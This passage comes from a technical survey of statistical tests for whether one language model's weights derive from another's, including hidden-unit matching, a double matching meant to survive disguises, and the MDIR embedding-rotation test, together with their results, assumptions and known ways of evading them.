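The p-values of different matrices within one layer are not independent. The gate and up matrices, for instance, share one order of hidden units, so combining their p-values could count the same coincidence twice. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues reported each p-value separately when they compared individual matrices of StripedHyena and Mistral 7B.

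### Results on published models

Zhu and colleagues tried the three versions of the test on 21 published models that have the Llama 7B architecture and publicly documented origins. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are dependent and 141 independent. The dependent pairs include parents with their descendants and models fine-tuned separately from the same parent.

The matching tests gave all 69 dependent pairs a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, near the limit of what standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent. The distance test gave each of them a p-value of at most 0.01. For the independent pairs, the p-values of all three tests were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theorems predict. The table shows the results for the eight comparisons with Llama 2 7B whose output differences appeared earlier.

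| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | True relation | Distance, 99 copies | Matching by weights | Matching by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (first generation) | independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | independent | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
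| Code Llama 7B | derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Orca 2 7B | derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | derived | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The theorems already guarantee the test's false-positive rate, so the experiment is mainly evidence of its power. It shows that ordinary further training leaves the order of the units largely intact, but as far as anyone knows, none of these developers had tried to hide where their models came from. At p-values this small, coincidence is not a realistic explanation for a positive result, so a sceptic would do better to look for a mislabelled file, a software bug or a broken assumption.

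Llemma is the hardest of these cases. *Code Llama* (2023) reports 500 billion tokens of training from Llama 2's weights, and *Llemma* (2023) reports another 200 billion for the 7B model. The total of 700 billion is slightly less than the 750 billion that Zhu and colleagues count. It is still about 35% of the number of tokens Meta used to train Llama 2, and the p-value remained too small to compute.

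The test also gave the right answer for a leaked model, Miqu-1-70B. An anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face in 2024, and people speculated that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him calling it a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* adds that the old model was based on Llama 2.

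Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu's up matrices with those of Llama 2 70B and again got a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539 against Llama 2 70B. Mensch had already disclosed Miqu's origin, so the test confirmed a known relation. But the result suggests that quantisation, which rounds weights to save space, does little to hide a model's origin. Rounding changes every weight slightly but leaves the units in the same order.

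### What the guarantee depends on

The theorems require assumptions about how θ₁ was trained but none about how θ₂ was trained. A developer who knows how their own model was trained can therefore test someone else's model without trusting what its owner says about it.

The roles can also be reversed, because both the distance test and the matching tests give the same kind of result whichever model's units the tester shuffles. It is enough for either model to meet the assumptions. For the test to flag independent models more often than it should, both developers must have broken the symmetry between hidden units, and in ways that happen to line up. There are a few ways this could happen:

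- **Learning rates that depend on a unit's number.** If two developers both made low-numbered units learn faster than high-numbered ones, the low-numbered units of the two models might come to resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues call this example contrived.
- **Structured starting weights.** Suppose that two developers both started with an up matrix in which unit 1 read only from channel 1, unit 2 only from channel 2, and so on. Units with the same number would be similar from the outset, and the matching test could report a tiny p-value even if the rest of the weights were random.
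- **Fixed dropout masks.** If two training runs used the same list of units to switch off, unit 17 would miss the same steps in both runs, which could make the two units alike. A more general version of Theorem 1 covers runs that draw their own lists at random.
- **Sorting the units after training.** A developer might put the most important units first, for instance to make pruning easier. If both models were sorted by the same rule, units with similar numbers might also have similar roles.

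None of these is usually part of training a language model, but a developer can rule them out for their own model only by checking its training code and any later processing. An outside investigator would need to see the same records for at least one of the two models.

Deliberate tampering is a more serious problem in a dispute. An accuser could run MATCH on their own model and a rival's independent model, then reorder their own model's units to agree with the result. The accuser's model would behave exactly as before, but the test would give an extremely small p-value. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because the reordered weights depend on the rival's and the two models are no longer statistically independent. To rule this out, an investigator should use a copy of the accuser's weights that verifiably dates from before the rival's model was available.

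Randomly reordering a model's units after training leaves the test valid but removes its power to detect derivation. If the two models are independent, they remain independent after either one is shuffled, so the false-positive rate does not change. If one derives from the other, the shuffle removes the evidence that the test relies on, and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as it would be if they were independent.

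Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this by disguising Llama 2 7B with shuffles, rotations and other changes that preserve its outputs. When they compared the disguised copy with the original, matching by weights gave a p-value of 0.517 and matching by activations gave 0.323, so neither version of the test distinguished the copy from an independent model.

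## A matching test for altered or differently built models

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for disguised models and models of different shapes. They call this the unconstrained setting because they assume nothing about how either developer trained their model or later changed its weights. The test matches the hidden units twice, using different evidence each time, and compares the two matchings with each other instead of with the units' numbering.

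### Two matchings of the same units

For an input *x* to a gated MLP, a hidden unit's entry in *Gx* is its gate activation and its entry in *Ux* is its up activation. The test has four steps for each layer:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the gate and up activations of every hidden unit at every token.
2. Pair the units of the two models by the similarity of their gate activations, using MATCH.
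3. Pair them again by the similarity of their up activations.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two matchings and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the same formula as before.

If one model derives from the other, a unit's gate row and up row come from the same unit of the parent, so both matchings should pair it with the same unit. Fisher's method then combines the results across layers.

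Suppose model B derives from model A and each has four hidden units. Someone then reorders B's units so that units 1, 2, 3 and 4 become units 3, 1, 4 and 2.

| Unit of model A | Partner by gate, before | Partner by up, before | Partner by gate, after | Partner by up, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Before the reordering, each matching has a correlation of 1 with the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Afterwards that correlation is 1 − 6 × 10/60 = 0, so a test based on numbering finds no relationship. But the two matchings still agree on every unit, so their correlation with each other remains 1. In real models, further training makes the two matchings disagree on some units. Reordering still doesn't change the number of agreements, but it can shift the correlation slightly because the gap between two different partners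 depends on how the units are numbered.

The gate and up rows have to move together because the MLP multiplies their activations unit by unit. In the two-unit MLP used earlier, the input (1, 1) gave the output (10, 14). Swapping only the rows of *G* changes the gate activations to (1, 3) but leaves the up activations at (4, −2). The hidden values become (4, −6), and the output becomes (−2, 10).

*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes that the hidden units of the usual gated MLP can be reordered but not freely rotated. The test also works only if reordering the rows of *G* alone generally changes the output, as Zhu and colleagues conjecture.

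### Why the test uses activations

A disguise that rotates a model's channels or replaces its normalization gains changes the rows of *G* but not the activations *Gx*. Zhu and colleagues also tried to undo rotations directly by solving for the matrix that best maps one model's weights onto the other's, but this was unreliable because the solution aligned independent models too.

Activations also make models of different widths comparable. A row of *G* has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B, so the cosine similarity between two such rows is undefined. But if both models process the same 1,000 tokens, every hidden unit in either model has a list of 1,000 gate activations. When one model has fewer hidden units, the test pads that model's list of units with zeros.

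### Results on ordinary and disguised models

Zhu and colleagues ran the double matching on the same 21 Llama-type models as before, using Wikipedia text. All 69 dependent pairs gave values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The values for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, both for single layers and for whole models. The table compares Llama 2 7B with three independent models and three that Zhu and colleagues disguised in the way described earlier.

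| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | True relation | Matching by weights | Matching by activations | Double matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, disguised | copy | 0.517 | 0.323 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5, disguised | derived | 0.688 | 0.857 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Nous-Hermes Llama 2 7B, disguised | derived | 0.772 | 0.240 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| LLaMA 7B (first generation) | independent | 0.595 | 0.253 | 0.049 |
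| AmberChat | independent | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.941 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | independent | 0.357 | 0.703 | 0.286 |

The first LLaMA would count as related to Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.05. About 1 in 20 independent pairs should fall that low by chance, so the p-value is unremarkable. A much stricter threshold would still have caught the related pairs, whose p-values were hundreds of orders of magnitude lower.

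### Layers retrained from scratch

Nobody can try every change that preserves a model's behaviour, so Zhu and colleagues tried to defeat their own test by replacing whole MLPs. In Vicuna 7B v1.5, they replaced one layer's MLP with a randomly initialized one that had twice as many hidden units, then trained it for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old MLP's outputs on random inputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers and compared the new layer with the same layer of Llama 2 7B.

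The test detected all 32 replacements. The values ranged from about 10⁻³²³ to 10⁻⁶¹⁴ for the first 30 layers, and were 10⁻²⁶ for layer 31 and 10⁻¹⁷⁴ for layer 32. The replacement for layer 31 was a poor copy, with an error nearly 200 times that of any other layer.

The new MLPs inherited no weights, so the test must have detected something they learned by imitation. Apparently, an MLP trained to compute the same function as another tends to develop similar hidden units, with similar gate and up rows paired in the same way. Theoretical work on identifiability studies how far a network's function determines its weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites a proof by Rolnick and Kording that, under certain assumptions, the boundaries between the regions where a network is linear determine its weights up to reordering and rescaling. Current gated MLPs do not have such linear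 regions, so the proof does not cover them directly, but it makes the test result less surprising.

Zhu and colleagues reason that if many sets of weights could fool the test, retraining would be as likely to reach one of them as to come close to the original. This is decent evidence that a model won't evade the test by accident, but weaker evidence that a determined adversary would fail, since an adversary would search for unusual weights rather than accept whatever ordinary training produced. The experiment also replaced only one layer of Vicuna at a time.

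The result also makes a positive test harder to interpret. Taken alone, a retrained layer is a student distilled from the old layer, and a student with its own random starting weights counts as independent. The double matching flags the retrained layer anyway. A student trained to reproduce its teacher's internal layers might therefore test positive without inheriting any weights. This experiment gives no reason to think that ordinary distillation, which copies only a model's final outputs, would trigger the test.

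### Stand-ins for other kinds of MLP

Some models have no gated MLPs. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, uses a plain MLP with two matrices, so each hidden unit has only one set of input weights and the test has no second set to match. For such models, Zhu and colleagues train a gated stand-in for each model's MLP. They feed random vectors from a normal distribution to the stand-in and the original, and train the stand-in to minimize the average squared difference between their outputs. The double matching then compares the two models' stand-ins.

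A stand-in can only approximate the original. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) proves that no single gated unit without added constants can reproduce a GELU unit, the type used in GPT-2. A gated unit multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input, so doubling a large input roughly quadruples its value but only doubles the value of an active GELU unit. The proof leaves open whether many gated units together could reproduce a whole MLP exactly.

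The procedure worked on the few pairs that Zhu and colleagues tried. These are the values for the first layer, after 30,000 training steps for the GPT stand-ins:

| Pair | True relation | Double matching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT2_PMC | dependent | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | dependent | 1 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| GPT-2 and artgpt2tox | dependent | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B | dependent | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
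| First GPT and GPT-2 | independent | 0.359 |
| First GPT and Llama 3.2 1B | independent | 0.481 |
| First GPT and DistilGPT2 | independent | 0.770 |

The gap is very large, but three independent pairs provide very little evidence about the false-positive rate, and all three include the same model. A tester should also start the two stand-ins from separately drawn random weights, because a shared start would make them dependent even if the original models were independent.

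### Which layers two models share

The double matching can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, so it can show where pruned layers came from. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, 896 pairs in all, and counted a value below 10⁻⁴ as a match.

Every layer of the 3B model matched exactly one layer of the 8B model, in the same order, and none of the other 868 layer pairs crossed the threshold. If the values behave like p-values, chance would produce about 0.09 false matches in 896 comparisons. The unmatched layers of the 8B model were 11, 17, 23 and 29. Meta had disclosed the pruning, and the even spacing of these layers looks deliberate, which supports the inferred mapping.

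The matching also shows which hidden units Meta kept. In the first layer, the 3B model's 8,192 units match units spread across the parent's whole range, so Meta did not simply keep the first 8,192.

Zhu and colleagues mapped four other pruned models in the same way, including two Sheared LLaMA models and Nvidia's Minitron.

| Pruned model | Parent | Layers matched | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 28 | 10⁻⁴ |
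| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 16 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Sheared LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 32 of 32 | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 23 of 24 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B Depth | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 16 | 10⁻⁹⁰ |

The test found no origin for layers 12, 13 and 14 of Llama 3.2 1B. Layers 7 to 11 match every third layer of the parent, from 9 to 21, so the three unmatched layers probably came from layers 24, 27 and 30. Heavy pruning and retraining can evidently hide the origin of single layers even when the rest of the model still reveals where it came from. The thresholds also differ from model to model. This is acceptable for mapping a known relation, but anyone testing a disputed one should fix the threshold in advance.

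Zhu and colleagues used the single matching by weights to compare individual matrices of StripedHyena and Mistral 7B. Besides the query matrix mentioned earlier, the first layer's value matrix gave a p-value of 10⁻¹¹⁴, its down matrix 10⁻⁷⁹ and its key matrix 10⁻⁷. The embedding matrix gave 10⁻¹⁶. The attention output matrix was borderline at 0.010, and the up matrix, like the gate matrix, showed no sign of a relation, at 0.716.

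Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two models probably share the embedding matrix and some of the attention matrices. They do not explain why the down matrix would match when the gate and up matrices of the same MLP do not. The test's p-values are exact only if the rows are interchangeable before training, as hidden units are, and the rows of a query or key matrix are not fully interchangeable under RoPE. The smallest p-values are therefore not exact probabilities, though they are still very strong signs of shared weights.

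### Why the result is not a proven p-value

The single matching has an exact p-value because shuffling one model's units changes the matching relative to a fixed order. In the double matching, the same shuffle changes both matchings together, so their agreement stays essentially the same. This protects the test against disguises, but shuffled copies then cannot show how much agreement to expect by chance, and so cannot provide an exact p-value.

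Independent models could in principle agree more often than chance would predict. If each had a hidden unit whose gate and up activations both respond to computer code, both matchings might pair these two units even though neither model inherited anything from the other. Even a small effect would matter because the test combines results across layers. If 220 of 11,008 units (2%) agreed for this reason, the correlation would be about 0.02 and the layer's p-value about 0.018. Combining 32 such layers would give a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴.

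The nearly even spread over 141 independent pairs is good evidence that this did not happen among those models. However, the models come from only six separately trained families, which limits how low a false-positive rate the results can establish. Fisher's method also assumes that the layers give independent evidence, but Theorem 3 proves this only for the single matching.

The evidence that the test withstands disguises is also empirical. Zhu and colleagues wanted two sets of activations that every behaviour-preserving change must transform in the same way, but they call this goal "aspirational" because nobody can list all such changes. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes a change that affects the two sets differently, which rescales the up branch and cancels the effect in the down matrix while leaving the gate untouched.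 Cosine similarity ignores changes in length, but a change that altered the similarities in one matching and not the other could hide a relation between two models.

Zhang and Goldstein add that some changes preserve behaviour only for particular weights. For example, a model allows more of these changes when several of its hidden units happen to have the same input weights. A list of behaviour-preserving changes that is complete for one model may therefore be incomplete for another.

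Recording activations also has practical drawbacks. The tester must run both models, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per weight. In a mixture of experts, the text must also be varied enough to activate every expert. Models that use different tokenizers are harder to compare because their activations don't line up token by token. MDIR, Zhang and Goldstein's method, avoids running the models and loads only one pair of matrices at a time.

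The choice of text may also affect the result. The single matching by activations has been proven valid for any text, but no such proof exists for the double matching. Ordinary prose might bring out more of the features that independent models share than random tokens would.

### Other routes to a guarantee

The version Zhu and colleagues published at ICML in 2025 still gives no exact p-values for this setting. Other methods provide guarantees, but each has an extra requirement or tests something different.

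*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact tests of whether another model was trained independently of one's own, based on the order in which one's own model was trained on its data. Because the tests examine the other model's behaviour rather than its weights, disguising the weights without changing the behaviour would not defeat them. But the tester needs the training records, which many companies will not release. The paper suggests disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests also require either a lot of text from the other model or the retraining of several models.

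*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses untrained models to estimate the correlation expected by chance. Across about 2,500 pairs of models with separate random starting weights, the correlations between outputs on 10,000 random inputs closely followed a bell curve centred on zero. This baseline does not account for any similarity that shared training data might add.

Thakur and Khoury instead compare the suspect's similarity score with the scores of known independent models. If the suspect scores higher than all *n* of them, the p-value is at most 1/(*n* + 1), provided an independent suspect would be exchangeable with those models. Their Llama 2 study used seven independent models, so the bound is 1/8, which is far too weak to support an accusation.

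*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for building a set of possible source models that includes all the true ones with a chosen probability. This guarantee does not by itself limit the chance that the set also contains an unrelated model, which is the error that matters most to a developer accused of copying. The experiments covered 455 models from Hugging Face with 135 million to 3 billion parameters.

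## Aligning embedding matrices by rotation

The tests by Zhu and colleagues mostly compare hidden units, and the version that withstands disguises has no proven p-value. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) introduced a method, MDIR, that starts from the embedding matrices instead. Zhang and Goldstein revised it in 2026. Each row of an embedding matrix belongs to a known token, so a tester can match the row for "the" in one model to the row for "the" in the other and only has to work out how the channels correspond. Zhang ran each comparison on an ordinary PC within an hour.

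### From shared tokens to a rotation

The embedding step works as follows:

1. Find the tokens that occur in both vocabularies and keep only their rows. This gives two matrices, *E* and *E*′, with *n* columns each.
2. Find the orthogonal matrix *R* that brings *ER* as close as possible to *E*′.
3. Find the permutation matrix *P* closest to *R*.
4. Add up the entries of *R* at the positions where *P* has a 1. The sum, *c*, is the test statistic.

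The trace of a matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Since *c* equals Tr(*P*ᵀ*R*), the papers call it the trace.

Step 2 has an exact solution. Rotating *E* does not change its length, so minimizing the distance between *ER* and *E*′ amounts to maximizing Tr(*R*ᵀ*M*), where *M* = *E*ᵀ*E*′. Entry (*i*, *j*) of *M* measures how well channel *i* of the first model agrees with channel *j* of the second across all shared tokens. A polar decomposition splits *M* into a symmetric matrix *S*, which only stretches, and an orthogonal matrix:

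*M* = *SR*

This *R* is the best rotation.

Suppose two models have two channels and share three tokens. The first model's vectors for these tokens are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The second model's are the same vectors with the channels swapped: (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 1). *M* then has the rows (1, 5) and (2, 1). Its polar decomposition gives a stretch with rows (5, 1) and (1, 2) and an *R* with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The stretch depends only on how the token vectors are spread out, and *R* is the swap. Because *R* is a permutation, *c* has its maximum value, 2.

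The solution is unique only if *M* has full rank, which requires at least as many shared tokens as channels. Most models have only a few thousand channels, and Zhang expects more than 10,000 shared tokens even when the tokenizer changes, because vocabularies tend to include the same single characters and common English words.

An *R* close to a permutation matrix is evidence that two models are related. The existence of a best rotation is not, because any two models have one. For an exact copy, *R* is the identity matrix and *c* = *n*. Reordering the copy's channels changes *P* but not *c*. For independent models, the entries of *R* should be small and scattered, with a typical size of 1/√*n*, or about 0.03 for 896 channels.

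A general rotation of the channels would defeat this step, because *R* would then recover that rotation, which is not close to a permutation. MDIR next uses *R* to undo the rotation inside the layers, then searches for matches in the attention matrices and among the hidden units. Zhang warns that the p-values for hidden units are less accurate because similar units may emerge in independent models during training.

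### Where the bound comes from

The p-value rests on the assumption that, for independent models, *R* is equally likely to be any orthogonal matrix. For one fixed permutation *P*, *P*ᵀ*R* is then also uniformly random, so *c* behaves like the trace of a random orthogonal matrix. That trace has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, however large the matrix is, and closely follows a bell curve.

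The bell curve is not accurate enough far out in the tail, where the probabilities have thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Zhang therefore turns to large deviation theory, which studies how fast the probability of very unusual outcomes shrinks. The proof treats the eigenvalues of *R*, which lie on a circle, as electric charges that repel each other. A large trace requires the charges to crowd towards one point, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the trace. For large *n*, the result is

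Probability(Tr(*R*) ≥ *c*) ≈ exp(−*c*²/2)

for *c* up to *n*/2, and the probability falls even faster beyond that.

This describes a limit as *n* grows and does not bound the probability for a model with 896 channels. *On some properties of orthogonal Weingarten functions* (2009) gives a formula for the exact average of every power of the trace. The odd powers average zero, and the even powers never average more than they would for a standard bell curve, so the average of exp(*c* Tr(*R*)) is at most exp(*c*²/2). Whenever the trace is at least *c*, that exponential is at least exp(*c*²), so the probability that the trace reaches *c* is at most exp(*c*²/2)/exp(*c*²) = exp(−*c*²/2). The "≈" can therefore be replaced with "≤" for every *n*.

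MDIR does not fix *P* in advance but picks the best of *n*! permutations. The probability that at least one of them reaches *c* is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which gives the final bound:

*p* ≤ *n*! · exp(−*c*²/2)

### A model with 896 channels

Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 channels. The natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199, so the bound falls below 1 only if *c*²/2 exceeds 5,199, which requires a trace above about 102.

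| Trace | *c*²/2 | Bound on the p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 94.5 | 4,465 | above 1, so uninformative |
| 103 | 5,305 | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 179.6 | 16,128 | about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ |
| 320 | 51,200 | about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 896 (exact copy) | 401,408 | about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰⁷¹ |

The bound goes from providing no useful evidence to providing very strong evidence as the trace rises by less than one unit. Zhang's original threshold of 2 × 10⁻²³, which corresponds to ten standard deviations of a bell curve, raises the required trace only from 102.0 to 102.5.

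The traces of 94.5 and 179.6 come from the experiment described earlier, in which Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The test result was not significant for an early checkpoint but was for a later one, so replacing the tokenizer hides the relation only briefly. Twelve billion tokens is very little training by current standards. Turning Code Llama into Llemma took 200 billion, about 17 times as many.

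Adding random noise is also a poor way to hide that a model is derived from another. Zhang describes a derived model's embeddings as *ER* + *N*, where *N* stands for the changes made by further training or tampering. Each entry of *M* adds up contributions from all the shared tokens, so random errors in different rows mostly cancel. With 150,000 shared tokens, embeddings that spread equally in all 896 directions, and noise as large as the embeddings, a rough calculation shows the trace falling by only about 0.15%, from 896 to about 895. Real embeddings spread much further in some directions than in others, so noise would obscure the weak directions first. But noise of this size would probably ruin the model before it hid the relation. Zhang suspects that further training with a high learning rate, especially for the embeddings, would evade the test better.

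### Results on derived models

Solving the formula for *c* makes the published p-values easier to compare. The last column of the table gives the trace that each p-value implies.

| Pair | How the second model was made | Channels | P-value | Implied trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and its Instruct version | fine-tuning | 896 | 10⁻¹⁷¹⁹³¹ | 896 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | fine-tuning | 4,096 | 10⁻³⁶³⁰⁰⁴³ | 4,096 |
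| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | continued pretraining | 3,584 | 10⁻¹³⁸⁴⁵⁴⁵ | 2,535 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | upcycling | 2,048 | 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ | 1,300 |

Fine-tuning leaves the channels almost exactly in place. Continued pretraining reduces the trace to 71% of its maximum and upcycling reduces it to 63%, but both traces remain far above the break-even values for these widths, about 227 and 165 respectively. In the upcycled pair, Zhang and Goldstein found that the embedding and attention matrices line up channel by channel, with no sign that Qwen had reordered or reselected the channels before enlarging the model.

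Pruning makes *R* rectangular, because the smaller model has fewer channels. For Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, the large entries of *R* form a sloping line, which shows that Meta kept about every second channel, in order. The reported p-value is 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸, but it is unproven even if uniformity holds, because the tail bound covers only square matrices.

Zhang thinks the true value is much smaller. There are about 10¹²³¹ ways to select 2,048 of 4,096 channels without reordering them, compared with about 10⁵⁸⁹⁴ ways to order 2,048 channels, so the correction for multiple permutations could be far smaller. The smaller correction would be justified only if the tester had decided to look for ordered selections before seeing the line.

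MDIR can also identify corresponding layers. It compares the attention value matrices for every pair of layers from the two models, then finds the best matching that keeps the layers in order. For Llama 3.2 1B, this gives layers 1 to 6 of the 8B parent, then every third layer from 9 to 30, then layers 31 and 32. The double matching by Zhu and colleagues had found no origin for three of the smaller model's layers. MDIR matches them to the parent's layers 24, 27 and 30, as the spacing of the other layers suggested. The attention matrices evidently retained clearer evidence of their origin than the MLPs, whose hidden units gave no significant match in MDIR either.

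Zhang and Goldstein also recovered the layout of SOLAR-10.7B, described earlier, by comparing its layers with those of Mistral 7B. One-to-one matching would pair each Mistral layer with only one SOLAR layer, so a tester needs the full grid of layer comparisons to see that the middle 16 Mistral layers appear twice in SOLAR.

### Whether the rotation is really random

All the p-values above depend on *R* being uniformly random when the models are independent. Zhang and Goldstein prove this for an *E*′ that has just been initialized with independent Gaussian entries. Rotating such a matrix does not change its distribution, and rotating *E*′ rotates *R* by the same amount, so no *R* is more likely than any other. The other matrix, *E*, can be any full-rank matrix, including a trained one. In a real dispute, however, both models have been trained, so the proof does not apply.

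The proof would extend to a trained *E*′ if rotating the channels before training had the same effect as rotating them afterwards. The final embeddings would then be as symmetric as the starting ones. Only one of the two models would need this property. But as described earlier, Adam does not treat all directions alike, and neither does AdamW. *Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, points out that a rotation preserves the sum of squared weights, so the weight decay in AdamW does not cause this.

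*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* proves that Muon, a newer optimizer, has the required symmetry. But developers who use Muon commonly keep AdamW for the embedding matrix, which MDIR analyzes first.

The same paper measured the effect in a transformer by training two copies that computed the same function and differed only in how the query and key vectors were rotated within each head. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent, but Adam made them diverge at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

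The size of the effect depends on the rotation. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained 16% slower when Adam worked in randomly rotated coordinates for all the weights at once. Rotating the weights that feed into each unit separately did no harm.

Some channels in trained models also behave differently from the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels sometimes took extreme values. If all directions were alike, large features would be spread thinly over many channels. Changing the normalization did not remove the effect, and rounding errors did not explain it, which left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause.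 A later LessWrong post comparing Adam with SGD is titled *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*.

If two independent models each have a few dominant channels, the test could produce a false positive, because the best rotation may map one model's dominant channels onto the other's. Each such pair could add nearly 1 to the trace, while a chance pairing adds only about 0.1.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how random these rotations are. It compared nine small Pythia models with 512 channels, each trained from its own random start. It aligned the models' activations rather than their embeddings and concluded that the best rotations were uniformly random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for random rotations, and their eigenvalues were spread evenly around the unit circle. However, a random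 permutation matrix would also pass both checks, since its distance from the identity is typically about 31.97 and its eigenvalues are spread almost evenly. The checks therefore could not distinguish independent models from a copy with shuffled channels.

McCann's third measurement is more relevant to MDIR. The rotations were on average 29.6 from the nearest permutation, which corresponds to a trace of 512 − 29.6²/2, or about 74. McCann attributes this closeness to the search for the best permutation, which finds some resemblance even in a random matrix. But for a random rotation of this size, even the sum of the largest entry in each row is only about 69. The measured rotations seem slightly closer to permutations than random ones would be, though sign flips, if the search permitted them, would explain part of the gap.

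An excess of a few units matters because the bound is so steep. For 512 channels, the break-even trace is about 73, which these independent models already reach. At a trace of 76, the formula would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁸. Activations may behave differently from embeddings. MDIR reported no significant relation between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and its control with two random seeds, discussed in a later section, was also negative. Still, a trace just above the break-even point should not count as evidence of derivation, even when its nominal p-value is tiny. A tester should compare it with traces from independent models of the same width.

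### What a p-value of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ means

For a model with 896 channels, a uniformly random rotation has a probability of at most 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of producing a trace of 320 or more. This p-value applies to two independently trained models only if their rotations follow the uniform distribution that far into the tail, which nobody has shown. A small departure from uniformity could change the true probability by thousands of orders of magnitude.

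Zhang defends such extreme values as reasonable for models with billions of parameters, since ordinary statistical studies have only hundreds or thousands of samples. Scale does explain the large exponents, but a model's parameters are not independent samples. The trace cannot exceed *n*, so the exponent cannot exceed about *n*²/4.6. For close relatives, the exponent mostly reflects the model's width. An exact copy gets about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰⁷¹ with 896 channels and about 10⁻³⁶³⁰⁰⁰⁰ with 4,096, although both are equally conclusive evidence of copying.

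Zhang also concedes that the true p-values are much larger than the reported ones because of limited numerical precision. Computing the polar decomposition with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers changed the result by about 1%, and Zhang considers an unlucky case in which errors halve the trace. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and its Instruct version, the p-value would still be about 10⁻⁴¹⁰⁰⁰. But the same error would eliminate the weaker result from the tokenizer experiment, because half of its trace of 179.6 is below the break-even point.

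Counting matched channels gives a less extreme p-value on a firmer basis. Like hidden units, channels start in an arbitrary order, and AdamW's updates don't depend on that order. If the models are independent, *P* is therefore equally likely to be any permutation, and the probability that at least *k* channels match the same-numbered channels in the other model is at most 1/*k*!. In the tokenizer experiment, 110 channels matched in this way after 1.64 billion tokens, which gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁷⁸ without assuming that rotations are uniform. Shuffling the channels defeats this count but doesn't change the trace.

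## Invariant statistics and similarity scores

Most published methods for comparing weights return a similarity score without a p-value. They usually compute an invariant statistic from each model, which is a set of numbers that stays the same when the model's units are reordered or rotated, and then measure how similar the two sets are. These scores are quick to compute, but they don't show how often independent models would score as high. That rate depends partly on how much of the weights the statistic keeps, which ranges from matrices with millions of entries to eight numbers for a whole model.

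### Products that cancel a disguise

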